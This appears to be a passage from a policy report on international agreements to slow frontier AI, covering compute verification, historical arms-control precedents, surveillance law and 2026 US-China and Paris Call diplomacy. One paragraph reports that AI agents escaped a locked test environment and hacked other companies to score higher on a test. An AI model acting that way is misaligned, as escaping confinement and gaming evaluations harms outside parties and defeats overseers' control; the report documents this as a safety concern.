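Whether hidden chips matter depends on the limit. Four proposed treaties would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or (in two cases) 10²⁷ operations. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a hidden site would take this long to reach each limit:

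| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A ban at 10²⁷ would therefore be fairly easy to verify today, while a ban at 10²⁴ would be very hard. But a fixed limit becomes less useful as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 6,000 in two years, few enough to hide from satellites.

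Slowing that decline would mean restricting research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including methods for finding covert projects and monitoring declared organisations. Research is harder to check than chips in principle, because a few people can begin developing a better algorithm with a small experiment.

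### What inspectors could use now

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control chips. Governments could already inspect data centres, monitor their electricity use and examine cloud companies' records. When the operator cooperates, software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network use, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

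More ambitious methods aren't ready. Chips could keep a count of their operations that the owner can't alter, or a developer could save snapshots during training and let inspectors rerun parts of it to confirm what happened. Ansari cites an estimate that building secure controls into chips would take 18 months to four years, and spreading those chips widely another four. Even if work began now, such chips would not be common before about 2032. By then, more countries might be able to make advanced chips without these controls.

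Ansari thinks it could be enough for tampering with the controls to leave evidence, as with nuclear inspections, even if the controls can be defeated. This is because the formula for restraint depends on how soon a rival discovers cheating. However, Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what would happen after they found a violation, and monitoring data centres has little value if nobody responds to violations.

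### Checking how people run models

An agreement might also limit how governments or companies use finished models, for example by banning large-scale automated hacking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which could help inspectors check an operator's account of how it used its chips without installing monitors on every chip. This method would cover only data centres that inspectors knew about, and inspectors would still need a way to judge whether the recorded work was allowed.

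Published weights are almost impossible to monitor in this way. The weights of Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would fit in the memory of three ordinary servers with eight H100s each. Those 24 chips are less than a quarter of the 100 that fit in a container, so satellites and electricity records wouldn't reveal them. Inspectors can easily see that a developer has published a model, but they can't find everyone who runs it. Any restraint on a dangerous open-weight model therefore has to come before its weights are published.

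### Fewer actors than the argument suggests

Many actors have older models, but an agreement to slow frontier training could begin with just the United States and China. Every frontier developer is in one of those two countries, and both governments have power over their own companies.

*Why the Sky is not Falling* (2019), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, made an early version of this reply. It argued that having access to AI is different from being able to use it well, that few armed forces would have the talent, data and computing power to use it widely, and that governments could control hardware more easily than algorithms. The point about hardware has held up well, but the one about talent has held up less well, since a single consultant using Claude could build an interception platform for Mali's security authorities.

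As training gets cheaper, more developers may also become able to build frontier models. The case for a two-country agreement is therefore strongest now, while few developers could break it and their data centres are too large to hide easily.

### The value of delay

An agreement can buy time even if not everyone joins, a point Suleyman makes himself. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes his book: "Buying time in an era of hyper-evolution is invaluable". Governments could use the time to improve safety measures, build defences and pass laws.

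How much time the members of a partial agreement gained would depend on whether outsiders could advance without them. If American and Chinese companies stopped training larger models, developers elsewhere would have no newer ones to distill and fewer published discoveries to copy. They might catch up with the existing frontier fairly quickly and then progress slowly. But if an outsider had enough chips to keep going, the members would lose their lead. A partial agreement is therefore more useful if it includes everyone who controls a large supply of chips.

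### Beliefs that defeat an agreement

Persuading governments that restraint is impossible can help make it impossible. In the stag hunt, a country should hold back only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. If experts convince both governments that the chance is only 50%, both will race, and the experts will appear to have been right. The same can happen when the game is repeated, because mutual restraint and mutual racing can both be self-sustaining.

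In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a country that wrongly trusts its rival gets the worst outcome, so optimism about restraint could be dangerous without verification. People who sell AI also benefit from the belief that nobody can stop its development, although that doesn't make the belief false. Predictions that restraint will fail are most useful when they identify what would have to change for restraint to work, such as how quickly inspectors could detect cheating.

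### Restraint on repression at home

All these arguments assume that governments would gain something from one another's restraint. That is plausible for frontier models, because a rival's model might threaten other countries, but much less plausible for surveillance at home. A ruler who uses cameras to find protesters gains nothing if a ruler elsewhere stops doing so. Such a ruler would rather everyone continued than everyone stopped, so the situation is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, and better verification wouldn't create a reason to agree.

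China shows how a government can restrain some uses of AI while expanding others. In 2023, Suleyman described its policy as having two tracks, with strict rules for civilian AI and few limits on military and security uses. He based this partly on conversations with Western defence and policy insiders, who may exaggerate a rival's freedom to act, but China's police contracts and censorship rules also show that regulation can coexist with repression. China and the United States could comply with a treaty on frontier training while their police kept using every system they already have.

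To get a repressive ruler to accept limits on AI, outsiders would have to offer something in return, such as trade or loans, or make the technology harder to buy. Restricting sales would require suppliers to coordinate, since a buyer refused by one can usually turn to another.

Repression across borders is a partial exception. When a foreign government threatens a country's residents, that country has its own reason to object, and it can retaliate by expelling agents or restricting trade. Two governments that pursue critics on each other's territory could both gain by stopping if they value control of their own territory more than the chance to silence people abroad.

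## Agreements to hold back technology: what has worked and failed

Governments tried to hold back several technologies before AI, with mixed results. Restraint has lasted longest where the technology depended on something scarce or few people badly wanted it.

| Technology | Who had the means | Scarce inputs | Visibility of cheating | Usefulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Four states in 1963, and perhaps dozens more with enough effort | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | High for tests, lower for hidden plants | Very high | Nine states have them |
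| Biological weapons | Most states with a drug industry | Few | Very low | Low for most armies | Nearly every state joined a ban, and the Soviet Union broke it |
| Strong encryption in the 1990s | Any good programmer | None | Low | Very high | The United States dropped most controls in 2000 |
| Heritable gene editing | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Few | Low until someone announces a birth | Low so far | Three known children |
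| Commercial spyware | Dozens of companies, and any government that can pay | Unknown flaws in phones | Moderate | High for police and spies | Wide use, and a voluntary code |

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

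The main agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons in return for promising to work towards disarmament. The other members promised not to build any and got help with civilian nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. By the agency's rule of thumb, a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and making either requires large, unusual factories.

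The treaty was only one reason that few countries built nuclear weapons. Many had an ally with nuclear weapons to protect them, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Kennedy's forecast may also have been too high. Some members of the treaty also broke it. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, and inspectors missed most of it until after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

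Nuclear designs spread more easily than nuclear material did. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took plans for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which still needed roughly a decade to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Of the three, only North Korea has built a weapon, and its first test used plutonium from its own reactor.

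Training a frontier model resembles this case because chips are scarce and countable, as plutonium is. Published weights, which anyone can copy, do not.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, when President Nixon's advisers judged that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal.

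The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992.

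Detection therefore took about 14 years. With the illustrative payoffs used earlier for repeated restraint, a leader who expected that delay would resist cheating only if they valued each year at least 95% as much as the one before. The United States kept to the treaty anyway, which suggests that it saw little to gain from these weapons. A treaty without verification can hold among countries that don't want the banned technology, but this one gave no protection against a country that did.

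In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheating and would expose companies' secrets. China's refusal to let outsiders see model weights is similar, and Chatham House treats it as a barrier to any enforceable AI agreement.

### Encryption in the 1990s

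For most of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so companies generally sold foreigners versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations.

US export controls on encryption software failed because people could write and copy the software easily. Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program, PGP, reached other countries soon after its release in 1991. His supporters later printed its source code in books, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages. American companies complained that foreign rivals were taking their customers, and online shops needed secure payments. The US government dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

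US export controls did delay the spread of strong encryption, since many foreign users of American browsers had weak protection for years. They also left a security risk behind. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys.

Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, so a rule against exporting published weights would probably fail as the export rules on encryption did. But the case for trying is stronger for a model that can build cyberattacks than it was for encryption, which mostly protects its users.

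### Heritable gene editing

Heritable editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit. CRISPR, a gene-editing method introduced in 2012, made it cheap enough for many laboratories to attempt. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China tightened its laws. By 2020 at least 75 countries prohibited the practice. Nobody has confirmed another such birth since.

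He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment was hard to spot in advance, and several foreign scientists who knew of his plans didn't stop him. Restraint seems to have depended less on detection or peer pressure than on how little anyone gained by breaking the rules. Parents can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by screening embryos, and a scientist who edits one risks their career. These incentives may be changing, since American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025. AI companies already earn enormous sums from the technology an agreement would limit, so disapproval from colleagues is unlikely to be enough to restrain them.

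### Spyware, the closest case to surveillance AI

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell to governments to secretly take over phones. Like face recognition, it has lawful uses, such as tracking terrorists, but rulers can also use it against their critics. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* reports that more than 80 countries have used commercial hacking tools, a category that includes spyware.

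The United States, acting alone, imposed the first strong limits on commercial spyware. In November 2021 it put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, on an export blacklist. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had used for repression. American officials had their own interest in these limits because Pegasus had been found on US diplomats' phones.

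Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring more countries in. It sets four principles for governments, which the NCSC lists as accountability (using hacking tools lawfully), precision (limiting unintended harm), oversight (supervising the tools' use) and transparency (knowing more about who supplies them). Twenty-five countries have signed its Code of Practice, according to Recorded Future, but the code is voluntary and has no inspectors. Israel was not among the first signatories. American policy has also wavered. In 2025 the US immigration agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel.

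Companies and researchers have probably done as much as the code to limit spyware. Apple and Google fix the flaws that spyware exploits, and researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab find traces of it on victims' phones. WhatsApp sued NSO, and a jury awarded it $167 million in 2025. A judge later cut the award to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users.

None of the methods used against spyware transfers easily to face recognition cameras. Someone whom police identify by camera has no infected phone for an expert to examine, and no company can issue a software update that protects people from being recognized. Many more firms sell face recognition than advanced spyware, and the buyers include ordinary police forces. An agreement to limit sales of surveillance AI would therefore start from a weaker position than the Pall Mall Process did.

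### Laws that limit AI surveillance

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed limits. Since February 2025 it has banned, among other things:

- untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or camera footage to build recognition databases;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation;
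- reading people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

It also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to respond to a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use first. A company that breaks the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

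The Act's largest gap is its exemption for systems that a government or contractor uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that wants to watch its opponents can call them a security threat. The Act also doesn't stop European companies from selling banned systems to police elsewhere. In 2025, Hungary tested the rules on police use when it banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Many thousands of people still marched in Budapest. Critics argued that this use of face recognition broke the Act, but the ban on live recognition doesn't cover searches of recorded footage.

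Countries outside Europe can join the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The European Union, Britain and the United States signed it that month. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. Under the convention, AI must be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party should consider whether some uses need a ban, but the convention bans none. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although their other human rights obligations still bind them. The convention does not cover national defence.

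Companies can set limits where the law doesn't, but doing so can hurt them. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Authoritarian states, then, aren't the only ones unwilling to accept limits on surveillance. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to resist similar pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place.

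### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking for a way to slow AI research. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that it had 1,324 signatures within days. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

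The letter says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress. It warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems (quoted in Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*). It also says that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

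The letter doesn't call for a slowdown now or specify when one should happen. That made it easier to sign, and it commits the companies to very little. But the letter is evidence against the claim that developers would never accept a shared limit, since senior people at rival companies publicly asked for the means to enforce one. Le360 names ten of the signatories' employers, none of them Chinese.

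A security failure at OpenAI had made the danger more concrete a week earlier. The company's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, and that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could strengthen its defences.

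### The United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. Economic officials had already discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced two modest steps, a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

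China confirmed both commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the same commitments. Neither government promised to stop building or using anything.

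A channel could still matter in a crisis, for example if one country mistook a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it only helps if both sides know when to use it, and nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing and Washington also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026).

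Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement. It is therefore weaker than the statement President Biden and Xi made in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, because an unwritten promise is easy to deny and almost impossible to verify.

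### Chinese official positions

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control. It opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and calls on suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of September 2025 lists loss of control over AI among the dangers, along with AI that helps people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

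In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for AI to be controllable as well as open. He later said in Washington that it must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

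Beijing probably doesn't regard loss of control as a purely Western worry, although an essay in a party journal isn't a commitment, and warnings about AI can also serve China's interest in slowing a rival that is ahead. The same documents make it less likely that China would negotiate over domestic surveillance, because if AI suppliers should respect each country's sovereignty and laws, other countries have no say in how a government watches its own population. "Control" in these texts can also mean the party's control over what AI says, as it does in China's rules for chatbots.

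### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Wider declarations have also become more specific about AI risk, though their signatories change. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, signed a declaration on open and ethical AI in Paris in February 2025, but that the United States and Britain did not. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that leaders from more than 20 countries called on 21 September 2026 for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems.

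The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

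The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. Developers commit to disclosing their models' known risks and having ways to shut down models within their control, even during training. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also acknowledge the danger that people will remove a model's safeguards, while preserving the benefits of open weights. The versions from the Dutch government and the Élysée, the French president's office, list verification among the urgent priorities, but Canada's does not.

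*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the declaration, although Bessent took part in the discussions. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked means of enforcement. It can serve as an example for an agreement on frontier training, but it can't be that agreement without the two governments that oversee every frontier developer.

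Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the "Dumfries House Principles", ten principles for responsible development. They grew out of a meeting hosted by King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. That is a very short timetable, given that negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol for inspecting biological weapons and still failed. The United States has also been withdrawing from international bodies, including the World Health Organization, and Chatham House says this has weakened the institutions such a framework would need.

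### Whether repression is on the agenda

The great powers have discussed several dangers that AI might pose to them both, but their commitments differ a great deal in substance.

| Subject | Where the United States and China stand |
|---|---|
| AI incidents | Published agreement on a channel, with no public definition of an incident |
| Nuclear decisions | Published statement in 2024 that humans should stay in control |
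| Other military decisions | An agreement that Bessent described but neither side published |
| Loss of control | General talk of guardrails and human control |
| Biological weapons | Each has raised the danger, but they have announced no joint limit on AI |
| Surveillance and censorship at home | Absent from the published accounts of the 2026 talks |

Biological weapons may be the most promising subject for a new agreement. Both countries already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and in September 2025 Trump proposed using AI to help verify compliance with it.

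The Paris Call covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, but it doesn't mention repression either. One of its signatories, Bahrain, is a monarchy whose citizens can't vote out their ruler. In 2021 Citizen Lab found that the phones of nine Bahraini activists had been hacked with Pegasus spyware, and attributed at least four of the attacks to Bahrain's government. Bahrain could keep every promise in the declaration and still use AI to track its critics.

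The closest thing to a global commitment against using AI for repression is a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that can't comply with international human rights law. But it isn't binding, it doesn't name any such systems, and each government decides for itself whether its surveillance and censorship systems are covered.
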